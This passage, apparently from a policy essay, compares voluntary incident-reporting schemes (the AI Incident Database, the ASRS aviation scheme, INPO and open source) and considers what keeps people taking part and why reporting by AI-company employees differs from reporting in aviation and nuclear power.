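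Without these four people, the database would probably have lost fewer than half of its incidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents (2020)* explains that the database credits an incident to the first person who submits a report of it, so a quick contributor gets the credit for articles that someone else might have sent a week later. This applies less to obscure incidents, which perhaps only a dedicated searcher would find.

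The AI Incident Database gives contributors recognition through a public leaderboard of top submitters and a calendar of each person's submissions. Evidence from open source suggests these could encourage people who care about their reputation, but they cannot explain why people made the 16 percent of submissions that were anonymous. Agarwal and Nene list the incentive for reporting as "None", which is right if incentives mean money or legal protection.

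Contributors risk little and may spend only a few minutes on each article, but the database has the same gaps as the news. Mengesha and colleagues think it is most likely to include dramatic incidents with articulate, English-speaking victims, and least likely to include slow harm to people who cannot get a journalist's attention. It will also leave out most near misses inside AI companies, the kind of event ASRS was built to collect.

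Organisations support the people who run the AI Incident Database. The Responsible AI Collaborative (2022), the non-profit behind it, announced a fivefold increase in funding when it recruited its founding staff. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave it $100,000, and three of the five people who wrote the editors' account worked at UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. In an appeal for sponsors, the database's team reported more than 400,000 active users in 2025 but said it needed ongoing funding. Sponsors get early access to data and a direct say in how the database develops. Sponsorship may keep the database open, but it also gives companies that sell compliance services some influence over a record in which their customers may appear.

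### Four possible conditions for lasting participation

People might keep taking part because they can see results, the burden on them is small, paid staff support them, and the government might regulate if the scheme fails. The schemes meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | ASRS | INPO | Open source | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible results | A newsletter and alerts, though few reports lead to an alert | Regular inspections and grades | Contributors can use the improved software | A public record, with little sign of what companies change |
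| Low personal cost | A short report that can protect a licence | The employer pays | Varies from one fix to years of work | A few minutes for most submissions |
| Paid support staff | Yes, but too few | Yes | In some projects | Yes, with uncertain funding |
| Threat of regulation | The FAA can already punish pilots | Strong | Almost none | Little effect on contributors |

Four schemes are too few to measure the effect of each condition, and all four have survived. But if a scheme has lasted without a condition, that condition isn't necessary for survival.

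Voluntary schemes can last without the threat of regulation, as open source has for decades with almost none. The threat seems to matter more for organisations than for individuals. Nuclear companies had a strong reason to inspect one another when the alternative was a stricter regulator or a closed plant, but a programmer who fixes a bug has nothing to fear from the government. In aviation, the FAA's existing powers give people a reason to report. Its promise not to suspend the licences of people who report is an incentive only if it suspends licences in other cases, so weaker enforcement could reduce the number of voluntary reports.

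In AI, duties to report incidents fall mainly on companies. Mengesha and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. These duties might persuade a company to let its employees take part in a voluntary scheme, but they give the employees little reason to do so.

There is better evidence that people keep taking part when it demands little of them personally. Most participants in all four schemes give up little, either because the task is short or because an employer pays for their time. The exceptions are the open-source programmers who do most of the work, and among the most experienced programmers, pay is a more common reason to continue. Standards committees fit the same pattern, since their long projects are hardest on people without an employer's support. The burden on individuals seems to matter more than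 the burden on companies, because INPO's inspections are demanding for the companies that take part.

Paid staff are probably necessary when strangers send in material that someone must check, protect and pass on. Volunteers could hardly promise pilots that they would read every confidential report within five days, and keep that up for 50 years. But more staff do not necessarily attract more participants. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) reached record levels while its budget stayed flat.

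Visible results matter more to people who get little else from taking part. A pilot who reports to ASRS gets protection even if NASA never uses the report, and a programmer who enjoys solving a problem has already had part of the reward. Axon's advisers and Access Now took part mainly to change what companies did, so they had little reason to stay once they thought they couldn't. An employee of an AI company who reports a danger with no prospect of payment is in a similar position. Feedback should therefore matter more in a reporting scheme for AI than in ASRS, particularly because a discouraged employee may be the only person who knows about the next danger.

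### Why AI is different

Pilots are exposed to the hazards they report. A pilot who warns of a confusing runway may have to land on it the following week, and colleagues have the same interest in getting it fixed. Employees of an AI company would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but that danger is uncertain and may be years away. Many other harms, such as a biased decision about someone's benefits, would never affect them.

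AI employees may also own shares in the company they report on, which can discourage or encourage reporting. Suppose an employee has $1 million of equity and a report would delay a model, lowering the value of the shares by 5 percent, or $50,000. If the report would also remove a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, it would save the employee an expected $100,000. But someone who plans to sell the shares soon may care more about the delay than about the disaster.

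Anonymity is also easier to protect in aviation than in AI. ASRS can remove the airline and date from a report of a missed altitude, and what remains is still useful but could have come from any of thousands of crews. A report from a small AI team is much easier to trace, and removing everything that could identify the team might leave little to learn from.

The nuclear comparison has a different weakness, which is that AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and one may gain when a rival has to delay a model. When American electricity companies founded INPO, most had a local monopoly, so they could help another company's plant without losing customers. AI companies also have no jointly owned insurer that would make each of them pay for the others' accidents. They may all fear the public reaction to a disaster, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island, but that is a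 weaker reason to let competitors' engineers inspect their work.

Immunity is the hardest part of ASRS to copy. The FAA can protect pilots because it imposes most of the penalties they fear. AI researchers have no licence to lose, and they mostly fear punishment by their employer. A government can ban retaliation, but it cannot simply waive a dismissal or the loss of unvested shares. An AI version of ASRS would therefore need companies to give up some of their power to punish, as airlines do when they sign reporting agreements with the pilots' union and the FAA.
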